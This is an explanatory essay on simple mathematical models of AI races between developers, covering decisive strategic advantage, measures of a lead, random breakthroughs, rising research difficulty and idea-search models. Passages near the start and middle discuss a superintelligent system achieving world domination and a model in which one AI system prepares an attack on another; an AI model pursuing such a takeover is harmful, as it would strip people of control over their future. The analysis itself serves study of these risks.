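# Simple models of an AI race: when a leader pulls away and when competitors stay close

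## What would it mean for one AI developer to pull away?

In an AI race, several developers, which may be companies or governments, compete to build the most capable AI systems. Researchers who study such races with small mathematical models first ask whether luck or skill eventually puts one developer too far ahead for the others to catch up, or whether the developers stay close together. The models come from probability theory, the economics of growth, and work on patent races, where firms compete to make a discovery first. Many of them treat progress as a series of breakthroughs that each raise a developer's capability, and track the gap between first and second place as the breakthroughs accumulate.

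Forecasters care whether one developer pulls away because it affects how many actors will have a say in a world with very advanced AI. The American research organisation RAND built a model of competing blocs that tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc has deployed it, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has accumulated. Under some conditions the blocs drift back towards balance, but under others deployment and reinvestment feed further progress until the second-place bloc can no longer recover, whatever its government does. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a version of this the polarity problem, which asks whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future. They lean towards several as the safer outcome. If each system had a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values, a single system would probably not share them, while a large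 population would include some that did and could bargain on humanity's behalf. They grant that constant warfare among the systems would undermine this advantage.

The question has also entered policy debates. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces American calls to race China to the belief that whoever first builds powerful enough AI can determine the course of civilisation. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for example, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Mateusz warns that if neither country can gain such a commanding lead, both could race and end up in something like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

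### When a lead is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extreme case its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage, in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A developer could be far ahead and still fall well short of this. Mateusz points to the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to achieve its aims although it was the stronger side by every measure. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. The second example is weaker because outsiders have little to gain there and have never tried very hard, as he partly concedes.

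Bostrom argues that whether a frontrunner gets that far depends on how two lengths of time compare. The first is the usual gap between competing projects, measured by how long after the first project the second reaches the same point. History offers some guide to this gap. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States. The second is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom distinguished between fast transitions (minutes, hours or days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries).

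Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If the transition takes two weeks, the leader completes it five and a half months before the follower begins, and during that time no competitor has anything comparable to the leader's superintelligent system. If the transition takes ten years at a steady pace, six months is a twentieth of it, and the follower's system is always much like the one the leader had six months earlier. The difference comes from the speed of the transition, not from how well the leader is run. Bostrom took the prospect of a single winner seriously because he thought a fast or moderate transition was more likely than a slow one.

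In comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that speed matters and put figures on the gains a small project would need. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He found it easier to imagine an abrupt change in what resources are worth, after which a company that had held 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90%. He thought the same change would matter much less if it came slowly, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

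*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on the previous chapter, describes what Bostrom called crossover as the point where most of the inputs to an AI's further growth come from the AI itself. Grace observed that before crossover, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A small project would therefore have trouble pulling away before then, however talented its staff.

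### Three measures of a lead

Bostrom's comparison starts with a lead in time and ends with a difference in power. These are separate quantities, and conflating them causes a lot of confusion about AI races. The capability gap is the leader's level minus the follower's, on some stated scale. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's. The time lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

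The three can move in different directions within a single race. Suppose a developer's level *X* grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square root, so that dX/dt = √X. A developer at level 100 is then gaining 10 points a year, and a developer at level 10,000 is gaining 100. The square root of the level grows at the rate (1/(2√X)) × √X, which is one half a year at every level, so a developer now at level *X* was at level (√X − 1/2)² a year ago.

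Suppose two developers follow this rule and the leader is one year ahead. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 9.5², or 90.25. When the leader reaches 10,000, the follower is at 99.5², or 9,900.25.

| Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.25 | 9.75 | 1.11 | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 9,900.25 | 99.75 | 1.01 | 1 year |

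The gap has grown about tenfold, the ratio has fallen almost to one, and the lag has not moved. Someone who looks only at the gap will conclude that the leader is pulling away, and someone who looks only at the ratio will conclude that the follower has all but caught up. Both have done their sums correctly. (At this pace the climb from 100 to 10,000 takes 180 years, but the unit is arbitrary, and weeks would serve as well.)

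The gap and the ratio also depend on the scale. If an evaluator reported the square root of *X* instead of *X*, the gap in the example would no longer grow; it would be one half at both dates. The time lag would still be one year, because the leader passed the follower's present position a year ago on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. This makes the lag the easiest of the three measures to compare across scales, and it explains why people so often describe leads in months.

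But the same lag in months can mean very different gaps in power. Kokotajlo argued in his essay that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world, and that if progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be worth as much. A commenter in the online discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* made a similar estimate from *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid progress. At the point in the scenario where AI has sped up algorithmic research a hundredfold, a project six months behind would not yet have AI at the level of the best human researchers. The commenter was judging by eye from a fictional timeline, so the estimate is not a forecast. It does show how a constant lag can go with an enormous ratio, whereas in the square-root example the ratio was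 close to one.

Kokotajlo's essay contained a toy model in which projects make innovations and either publish them or keep them private. Every project can use the public pool plus its own private stock, so the project with the largest private stock is ahead, even if the others combined innovate much faster. Say the public pool holds 1,000 ideas, the leader has 60 private ideas and each of ten competitors has 50. The competitors have 500 private ideas among them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,060. This answers the objection that a project must out-innovate the whole world before it can lead the world. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, however, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in clock time. The debate over whether acceleration shortens leads depends largely on that distinction.

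The time lag can also differ from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In the square-root example both are one year, because the follower moves along the same path at the same speed as the leader did. A follower that also learns from the leader closes the early part of the gap faster than the last part, when there is little left to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve months, both taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

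### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

A model of luck in a race needs a rule for when breakthroughs happen, and the simplest is a Poisson process. In any short period, a developer has a small chance of a breakthrough. That chance is proportional to the length of the period and does not depend on what happened earlier. The arrival rate is the expected number of breakthroughs per unit of time. At a constant rate of two a year, a developer waits six months on average for the next breakthrough, but the waits vary widely, and about one year in seven passes without one. A developer that has already waited eight months still has an expected wait of six more.

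Suppose two developers make breakthroughs at the same rate. The first developer's lead, meaning its breakthroughs minus the second's, then rises or falls by one with each new breakthrough, with even odds. This is a random walk, like the path of a person who tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to go left or right. The lead averages zero, but its typical size grows as the square root of the number of breakthroughs, reaching about 10 after 100 breakthroughs and about 100 after 10,000.

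So luck alone does open a gap between equals. After 100 breakthroughs a typical score is 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.22. After 10,000 it is 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The gap has grown tenfold while the ratio has shrunk, much as in the square-root example, but here the time lag grows too, from about five years to about fifty if each developer makes two breakthroughs a year. The follower will still draw level eventually, because a random walk with even odds is certain to return to zero if it goes on long enough. But the average wait is infinite, and a leader who is merely lucky can stay in front for a very long time.

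In this model, a more skilled developer makes breakthroughs at a higher average rate. Suppose one developer averages 2.2 breakthroughs a year and the other 2. The better developer's expected lead grows by 0.2 a year, while the typical swing due to chance after *t* years is the square root of 4.2*t*. The two are equal after 105 years, so for the first century an observer who saw only the number of breakthroughs would have a hard time telling a ten per cent advantage in skill from luck. With rates of 3 and 2, they are equal after five years. In both cases the expected lead eventually exceeds the typical swing, which grows only with the square root of time, and the gap between the developers then widens roughly in proportion to time.

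### What a simple model is for

Simple models of an AI race make unrealistic assumptions, such as that laboratories make breakthroughs of identical size at a constant rate, in isolation from one another. These models can't show that their assumptions hold, but they show what follows from them, and a reader can see which assumption produced which result. *A Toy Model of the Rat Race* (ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner, 2007) reduces competition to two rules: the leader advances to stay ahead of its nearest neighbour, and each of the others advances by an amount that depends on its distance from the leader. The paper found that the population behaves quite differently as the average size of the jumps changes, and because the model is so simple, this behaviour has few possible causes.

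Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's work on the polarity problem shows the risk of pulling away as well as the benefit. In their basic model, each AI system goes through a takeoff, which ends when it can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The first system then prepares an attack, and the second, which starts later, prepares a defence. Takeoff lasts equally long for both, so the first system wins whenever the attack takes less time to prepare than the lag and the defence time combined. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready 25 days after the first system's takeoff ends, and the second system survives. If the lag is 25 days, the defence would not be ready until day 35, so the first system wins.

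The algebra is correct, and it seems to contradict Bostrom, since the speed of the transition was half of his argument. But the cancellation depends on two assumptions, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein state openly: both systems take equally long over takeoff, and a system has no defence until its takeoff is over. In the model, a follower nine-tenths of the way through a ten-year takeoff is as helpless as one that began yesterday. If partial progress gave partial protection, the length of the transition would matter again, for the reason Bostrom gave.

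Models of an AI race can use four ingredients, and adding them one at a time makes it easier to see which one causes each effect. The first is luck, in the form of breakthroughs that arrive at random. The second is the average research effort a developer needs to find its next breakthrough, which may rise as the easier discoveries run out. The third is catch-up, in which a developer behind the frontier copies, hires from or learns from the leader, and so may take the same step faster than the leader did. The fourth is feedback, in which a developer's current AI helps build its next one, so developers progress faster as their AI becomes more advanced.

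## Do harder breakthroughs keep competitors close?

It is easiest to judge whether harder breakthroughs keep competitors close by first looking at a race in which breakthroughs never get harder. If two equal developers each make breakthroughs at random, averaging two a year, then after ten years each has about 20, and the leader is ahead by about five on average (0.8 times the square root of their combined total of 40). After forty years each has about 80, and the average lead is about ten.

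The lead also changes hands, though less often than most people would guess. Over forty breakthroughs, the two developers draw level about four times on average. Each time, the old leader and the old follower are equally likely to go ahead next, so the lead changes about twice. In roughly one race in four, the developer that made the first breakthrough never falls behind during those ten years.

The arcsine law, a theorem about long random walks, describes how two equal developers share the time in the lead. The chance that a given developer leads for less than a fraction *x* of the race is (2/π) × arcsin(√x). An even split is the least likely result. The chance that each leads for between 40% and 60% of the time is only 13%, while the chance that one of them leads for at least 90% is 41%. In one race in five, one developer leads for more than 97% of the time.

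This happens because a gap has no tendency to close once it has opened. A developer that is five breakthroughs ahead after ten years has a 57% chance of staying ahead throughout the next ten. So seeing the same laboratory in front for nine years out of ten is weaker evidence of its talent than it seems. The follower still has a real chance of catching up, and some models of policy depend on it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that may cut corners on safety to win. Their technical knowledge grows by chance, so the state that starts behind may catch up or overtake.

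### When each breakthrough is harder than the last

Now suppose each breakthrough takes twice as much research effort as the one before, so a developer with constant effort finds each one at half the rate of the last. Neither developer copies the other, and they are still equally skilled.

The leader now works on a harder problem than the follower. When the leader is one step ahead, the follower makes breakthroughs at twice the leader's rate. Breakthroughs arrive at random, so each competitor's chance of making the next one is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The leader's chance is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. When the leader is two steps ahead, the follower is four times as fast and the leader's chance is 1/5. At three steps, it is 1/9. In general, a leader *k* steps ahead has a chance of 1/(1 + 2^k), so the further ahead it gets, the more likely the next breakthrough is to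 narrow the gap.

These probabilities also determine how often each gap occurs in a long race. Over time, the gap must widen from none to one about as often as it narrows from one to none, because the two moves alternate. From a tie, the next breakthrough always opens a gap of one. From a gap of one, it closes the gap two times in three. The share of ties is therefore 2/3 of the share of one-step gaps, so one-step gaps are 1.5 times as common as ties. In the same way, 1/3 of the one-step share equals 4/5 of the two-step share, and 1/5 of the two-step share equals 8/9 of the three-step share. If ties have a weight of 1, one-step gaps have 1.5, two-step gaps 0.625, and all wider gaps together about 0.158. Dividing each weight by the total of 3.28 gives the long-run shares.

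| Leader's gap | Chance that the leader makes the next breakthrough | Share of breakthroughs that leave this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Level | (no leader) | 30% |
| One step | 1/3 | 46% |
| Two steps | 1/5 | 19% |
| Three or more | 1/9 or less | 5% |

The average gap stays just under one step however long the race lasts, whereas with constant rates it would grow without limit. These figures count each breakthrough equally, regardless of how long it took. The average gap would be smaller if weighted by calendar time, because wide gaps end sooner. After the same total number of breakthroughs, a tie lasts on average 25% longer than a two-step lead, because a follower two steps behind is working on an easier step.

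A large head start doesn't last either, because however far behind a follower is, it needs less time on average to reach the leader's current level than the leader needs for its next breakthrough. Suppose the leader is ten breakthroughs ahead and needs a year on average for its next one. The last breakthrough the follower needs to catch up takes half a year on average, the one before that takes a quarter of a year, and the times keep halving for earlier ones, so all ten take slightly less than a year.

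Halving the rate at each step is a steep rise in difficulty. A gentler rise also keeps competitors close, but less tightly. If a developer finds each breakthrough at 90% of the rate of the one before, the average gap settles at about two and a half steps. At 99% it settles at about eight. Rising difficulty also limits the effect of skill. A developer that is twice as fast at every step would keep pulling away if the rates were constant. Under the halving rule, it loses its advantage once it is one step ahead, because its next problem is then twice as hard as its competitor's. A developer ten times as fast loses its advantage when it is a little over three steps ahead.

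### Why the time lag does not shrink

Harder breakthroughs keep competitors close when the gap is counted in breakthroughs, but not when it is measured in time. Suppose the first breakthrough takes six months on average, the second a year, the third two years and so on, and one of two equal developers starts a year before the other. On average, each needs 15.5 years of work to reach its fifth breakthrough and 31.5 years to reach its sixth, so the follower reaches both a year after the leader.

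The same argument works however much search effort each level requires. Let *F*(*X*) be the average time a developer needs to reach level *X* from scratch. On average, a leader that starts at date 0 reaches level *X* at *F*(*X*), and a follower that starts at date *H* reaches it at *H* + *F*(*X*). The difference is *H* at every level, because *F*(*X*), which contains all the difficulty of the research, cancels. The proof requires only that both developers follow the same law, apply the same constant effort and learn nothing from each other.

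As breakthroughs get harder, a one-year lead becomes a smaller fraction of each step. At the start of this race, a year covers the whole first breakthrough and half of the second. Between the sixth and the seventh, which are 32 years apart on average, it covers about 3% of the step. The leader has each new capability to itself for a year and then shares it with the follower for decades. Anyone who compared the two at a random date would probably find them level and might conclude that the head start had worn off, even though the follower was still a year behind.

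The constant lag is an average, and luck scatters the actual dates around it, more widely when breakthroughs get harder. At the sixth breakthrough, the arrival dates of two equal developers typically differ by 26 years under the halving rule, compared with less than two years at a constant rate of two breakthroughs a year. Much of the increase comes from the research taking ten times as long. The rest comes from the last breakthrough taking about half of the total time under the halving rule, so good luck on earlier breakthroughs is less likely to offset bad luck on the last.

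Bostrom compares a follower's lag behind the leader with the length of the transition to superintelligence. Since harder research cannot shorten the lag, it can help the follower only by lengthening the transition, which makes the same lag matter less.

### When the gap and the ratio shrink

Counting breakthroughs one by one is convenient for studying luck. Economists usually describe search costs with a level that rises smoothly, and the standard equation has a history that matters here. In a lecture on *Human Capital and Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones explains that the growth models of the early 1990s made progress proportional both to the number of researchers and to the existing stock of ideas. A constant number of researchers would then produce constant percentage growth for ever. In 1995 another economist, Charles Jones, pointed out that research effort had been rising for decades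 while growth had not sped up. He proposed a more general idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × A^φ × L^λ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *L* is research effort and δ is a constant. If the exponent λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many new ideas, because some of their work is duplicated. Past discoveries make new ones harder if the exponent φ is negative and easier if it is positive. The earlier models had φ = 1.

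Economists have several explanations for the value of φ. It is negative if researchers draw ideas from a fixed pool and keep only those that beat the best so far, but it can be as high as one if they combine old ideas into new ones. Benjamin Jones's own explanation, the burden of knowledge, is that a growing stock of ideas opens new possibilities but also takes longer to learn, so researchers train for longer and specialise more narrowly. He notes that inventors are now older when they file their first patents. In the early twentieth century, when quantum mechanics replaced much of the older theory in physics, physicists began doing their great work at younger ages.

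Applying the equation to a race means giving each developer its own level *X* and holding its effort constant, so that dX/dt = c × X^φ. This departs substantially from Charles Jones's model, where *A* is a pool of ideas that a whole economy shares, because here no developer benefits from another's discoveries. The capability gap changes at the rate c × (X_L^φ − X_F^φ), where *L* is the leader and *F* is the follower. Since the leader's level is higher, the gap grows if φ is above zero, stays constant if φ is zero and shrinks if φ is below zero. The capability ratio depends on percentage growth, which is c × X^(φ−1), so the ratio grows if φ is above one, stays constant if φ is one and shrinks if φ is below one.

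The next table shows this for a leader and a follower that stays one year behind. It compares them when the leader is at level 100, gaining 10 points a year, and when the leader reaches 400.

| φ | Gap, leader at 100 | Gap, leader at 400 | Ratio, leader at 100 | Ratio, leader at 400 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 1.12 | 1.01 | Both shrink |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.11 | 1.03 | Gap holds, ratio shrinks |
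| 1/2 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 1.11 | 1.05 | Gap grows, ratio shrinks |
| 1 | 9.5 | 38.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | Gap grows, ratio holds |
| 3/2 | 9.3 | 69.4 | 1.10 | 1.21 | Both grow |

Because the follower is always a year behind, the gap in points equals the leader's progress over the last year. The gap therefore grows whenever the leader gains more points each year than the year before. The ratio between their levels grows only when the leader's percentage growth rate rises, which is a much stronger condition. Most of the disagreement about whether harder research brings competitors together concerns values of φ between 0 and 1, where the gap grows but the ratio shrinks.

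The word "harder" has the same ambiguity. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, says advances become easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the dividing line at one instead of zero. They apply Charles Jones's equation to algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and ask whether its growth rate can rise while research labour stays fixed. That requires φ to be above one, and they report that studies of traditional industries put it well below. If φ were one-half, research would be getting easier by the first standard and harder by the second.

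The choice between measuring the gap as a ratio or as a difference in points affects how people read the progress of smaller developers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that AI strategy and policy should be re-examined because "meek" models, which have small compute budgets, are becoming more capable, although large corporations dominate the training of many of the most advanced systems. A shrinking ratio would support that argument where a model's value depends on its proportional distance from the best. It would offer less support where a developer's customers or army care about the remaining difference in points.

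### When research effort grows

All of this assumed constant effort. AI developers have been spending more each year, and growing effort, unlike rising difficulty, can shorten the time lag.

Suppose that a developer's level depends on the total research effort it has put in, and that the leader has a head start of 1,000 researcher-years. Each developer then employs 1,000 researchers in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. At the end of the first year the leader has put in 2,000 researcher-years and the follower 1,000, a total the leader had reached a year earlier. At the end of the second year the totals are 4,000 and 3,000, and the leader had reached 3,000 six months earlier. At the end of the third they are 8,000 and 7,000, and the leader had reached 7,000 three months earlier. The gap is still 1,000 researcher-years, but each developer now does that much work in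 three months instead of a year.

This happens for any φ, because the same total effort brings both developers to the same level. But it depends on the follower's budget matching the leader's. If the follower's budget also lagged by a year, the follower would repeat the leader's history and stay one year behind.

A lasting advantage in effort therefore gives a lasting lag. Suppose that the leader always applies *s* times as much effort as the follower, and that both budgets grow at the continuous rate *g*. After a long period of such growth, each developer's total effort is its current effort divided by *g*, so the leader's total is also *s* times the follower's. To find the time lag, ask how long ago the leader's total was *s* times smaller than it is now. At growth rate *g*, the answer is

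time lag = ln(s) / g

If effort grows fivefold each year, *g* is ln 5, or 1.61. A leader with three times the follower's effort is then 1.10/1.61 = 0.68 years ahead, or about eight months. Eight months ago the leader was spending what the follower spends now, so the follower's capability lags by the same amount of time as its budget. Search costs do not appear in the formula, and neither does λ, since duplication slows both developers alike.

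| Growth of effort | Leader has 1.5 times the effort | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| Twofold a year | 7 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| About 7% a year | 6 years | 16 years | 34 years |

The budgets in the table are illustrative, but when spending in a field grows several-fold every year, a competitor can be outspent three to one and still be less than a year behind.

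The formula also shows that if effort stops growing, the lag starts to lengthen and competitors no longer stay close. Suppose the leader has three times the follower's effort, and both budgets grow fivefold a year until they are frozen. Three years after the freeze, the lag has risen from eight months to about two years and five months, and it then rises by another eight months every year. The leader's total effort is still three times the follower's, but the follower takes longer to reach the leader's earlier total because its effort is no longer growing. A shortage of chips, power or money that held every budget at its present level would therefore lengthen the lag, even if it affected all developers equally.

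### How fast has research become harder?

The best-known evidence on how much effort it takes to find new ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of American industries and firms. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

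They define research productivity as percentage growth divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimate by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In the 2017 working paper that preceded the article, they found that research effort in the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, because growth itself slowed by less than half. Nearly all the extra researchers were therefore needed to keep growth from slowing further.

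The fall in research productivity varies by field and by how it is measured. For chips, it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on whose research the economists count, and reaches 347-fold if they count only Intel's. Productivity in research on crop yields mostly fell, but on one of two measures it rose slightly for cotton. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas can get easier to find for a while before they get harder. Among listed firms, it fell by about 9% a year on average, so a firm needed about fifteen times as many researchers as it had thirty years earlier to get the same growth in revenue. A 2020 follow-up, which the blog Nintil discusses, found a similar decline among firms in Germany and China.

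Chip density doubled about twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold rise in the effort per doubling means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. Difficulty rose much more slowly than under the halving rule. If two chip makers worked in isolation with constant effort, and each doubling took a single random breakthrough, the average gap between them would settle at about two doublings, or a fourfold difference in density.

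Critics mostly accept these numbers but dispute what they measure. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on counting an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea instead counts as a fixed number of added transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the period in which Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold fall. The critics also object that Bloom and colleagues switched units for medicine, measuring ideas in added years of life instead of percentages because life expectancy had tended to rise in a straight line. If economists choose the unit that makes the output of ideas look steady, any growth in the number of researchers will appear as a fall in their productivity.

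This objection is right about the title, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it, saying in the working paper that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For a race, though, both counts are useful, and a single value of φ fits them. The working paper estimates φ at 0.8 for Moore's law. With an exponent between zero and one, each researcher adds more transistors as the technology advances, but those transistors are a smaller percentage of the total. If two isolated chip makers put in equal, constant effort, the gap between them in transistors would therefore grow while the ratio shrank, as in the middle of the table of exponents.

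Other economists have questioned whether ideas are the bottleneck. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has also held fairly steady, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can change how readily they file, but the result makes it harder to blame slow growth on a shortage of ideas.

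*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper based on US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, reports that the returns to research rose sharply. It concludes that firms' discoveries must also have become obsolete faster as rivals' new technologies displaced them. On this account, firms find useful ideas more easily than before but benefit from them for less time. A developer could then lose its lead even if ideas had not become harder to find, so falling growth per researcher does not by itself show why competitors are close.

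Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their estimates imply very different races in different fields. They write research productivity as proportional to *A* to the power −β, where β is 1 − φ, so a high β means that percentage growth gets harder quickly. When effort grows at a steady rate *g*, each developer's level grows at *g*/β. A leader with *s* times a competitor's research effort is ahead by a time lag of ln(*s*)/*g*, which makes its capability *s* to the power 1/β times the competitor's. The working paper puts β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, an isolated competitor with three times another's research effort would end up only 1.4 times as productive.

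For Moore's law, with β at 0.2, the same threefold advantage would give a ratio of 3 to the fifth power, or 243. With research effort growing at about 7% a year, as it did in semiconductors, the leader would be sixteen years ahead. Such a lead is hard to believe when chip makers read the same papers, buy machines from the same suppliers and hire one another's engineers. In a field with such a low β, harder breakthroughs have far too little effect to explain why firms stay close, so the main reason must be what they learn from each other.

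## Does it matter how unequal breakthroughs are in size?

Counting breakthroughs treats them as equal, but one may be worth more than a hundred others. A developer lucky enough to make one that large might pull far ahead, even in a field where progress keeps getting harder. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models breakthroughs that differ in size and become rarer over time. Researchers search a fixed pool of possible techniques by drawing one at random in each trial. They keep a technique only if it beats the best they already have, which counts as a breakthrough. Most trials produce nothing useful.

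### Why new bests become rarer

If a developer has made nine trials and makes a tenth, each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the tenth has a 1/10 chance of setting a new best. After *n* trials, the next has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance. *A record-driven growth process* (Godrèche and Luck, 2008) derives this result for records in general. It depends only on how the trials rank against each other, so it holds for any continuous distribution, whether brilliant ideas are common or almost absent. On average, 10 trials produce 2.9 new bests, 100 produce 5.2 and a million produce only 14.4.

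The same rule gives the wait for the next breakthrough. After *n* trials, the chance that no new best appears before the total reaches *m* is n/(n+1) × (n+1)/(n+2) × … × (m−1)/m, which simplifies to *n*/*m*. A developer that has run 100 trials therefore has a 50% chance of finding nothing better in the next 100, and a 10% chance of finding nothing better in the next 900. So the next breakthrough typically takes as much effort as all the previous ones together. The halving rule, under which each step took twice the effort of the last, assumed a similar rise in difficulty, but here the rise follows from the model.

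Kortum wanted to explain why research employment in American industry had grown so much while the number of domestic patents had stayed roughly flat. He set out this puzzle in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994). In his model, the rate of new bests equals the current rate of trials divided by the total number of past trials. If research grows at a steady rate, the rate of trials and the total eventually grow at the same pace, so the rate of new bests stays constant. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, disputes that patenting stayed flat, citing evidence that yearly patents and academic publications have risen substantially.

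The result also depends on the pool staying fixed. In his lecture, Benjamin Jones contrasted Kortum's model with one in which each discovery improves the pool, so every new idea beats the current best by some random percentage. Breakthroughs then don't have to become rarer. If two equal developers each had their own pool of this kind, with an average improvement of about 10%, the median ratio between their best ideas would be about 2.4 after 100 trials each, and it would keep growing. But this model is equivalent to setting φ to one, as the growth models of the early 1990s did, and it conflicts with the historical record in the same way.

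### Who holds the best idea

If two developers search the same fixed pool and one makes 60% of all the trials, that developer has a 60% chance of having made the best one, because every trial is equally likely to be the best so far. This is true after a hundred trials or a million, and for any continuous distribution.

When breakthroughs were equal steps at constant rates, a developer with a 3-to-2 advantage eventually pulled out of reach. In the search model, the same developer is still behind in four races out of ten, however long they last, because its extra effort gives it more chances to find the best result, but only the best result counts.

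Within a single race, the lead changes less and less often. It changes only when the follower finds a new best. For two equal developers, the lead changes an average of about 0.35 times with each doubling of their total trials. If they search at constant effort, the expected number of changes is about 0.35 between years 10 and 20, and the same between years 20 and 40.

The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower has to beat the best idea either developer has tried, and it has an even chance of doing so only after making as many further trials as both have made so far. If both have made the same number, this triples the follower's total. After ten years at constant effort, the follower would need another twenty. If its effort grows fivefold a year, it would need about eight months. Neither figure depends on how much better the leader's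 idea is.

### How far ahead the leader is

The size of the lead depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises. Charles Jones's general rule is that after *K* trials, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*, with some random variation, so the best idea improves until better ones are that rare. A slightly better idea is much rarer in a thin tail, while in a heavy tail an idea twice as good may be only half as common.

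The heaviest tails here are power laws, in which the chance that an idea exceeds quality *x* is *x* to the power −α. To find the typical ratio between two equal developers, suppose that someone multiplied all of the second developer's results by *r*. High scores would become r^α times as common, which has the same effect on its best as making r^α times as many trials. The first developer would then have one trial for every r^α of its competitor's, so its chance of still holding the best would be 1/(1 + r^α). This is therefore the chance that the first developer's best is more than *r* times the second's. Since either could be the leader, the chance that the leader is more than *r* times ahead is

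2 / (1 + r^α)

This equals one half when r^α is 3, so the median ratio is 3 to the power 1/α. If α is 1, the median ratio is 3, and in one race in ten the ratio is at least 19. Those two figures fall to 1.7 and 4.4 if α is 2, and to 1.3 and 2.1 if α is 4. They don't depend on the amount of searching.

If the tail is exponential, the same argument works with addition in place of multiplication. The median gap is ln 3 (about 1.1) times the average quality of an idea, however long the search lasts. A normal distribution has an even thinner tail, so the gap slowly shrinks as the search continues.

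| Distribution of ideas | Typical best after 1,000 trials | Typical best after 1 million trials | Median lead between equal developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.2 | 4.8 | Gap falls from about 0.32 to 0.22 |
| Exponential | 7.3 | 14.2 | Gap stays at 1.1 |
| Power law, α = 4 | 6.2 | 35 | Ratio stays at 1.3 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 38 | 1,200 | Ratio stays at 1.7 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1,440 | 1.4 million | Ratio stays at 3 |

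The units are standard deviations above the mean for the normal distribution, multiples of the average idea for the exponential, and multiples of the worst idea for the power laws. The number of trials is per developer.

Kortum chose a power law because it means each new best beats the old one by the same percentage on average, however good the old one was. With an exponential tail, the average gain is a fixed number of points instead. He showed that only the power law turns a constant flow of patents into steady percentage growth in productivity, which was roughly the pattern in the American data.

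The two cases are the same race measured on different scales, because the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail. If α is 2 and an evaluator reports the logarithm of capability, the ratio of 1.7 becomes a fixed gap of 0.55. So whether AI research has a heavy tail depends on how capability is measured. The choice of scale does not affect who is ahead or how much more searching the follower must do to overtake.

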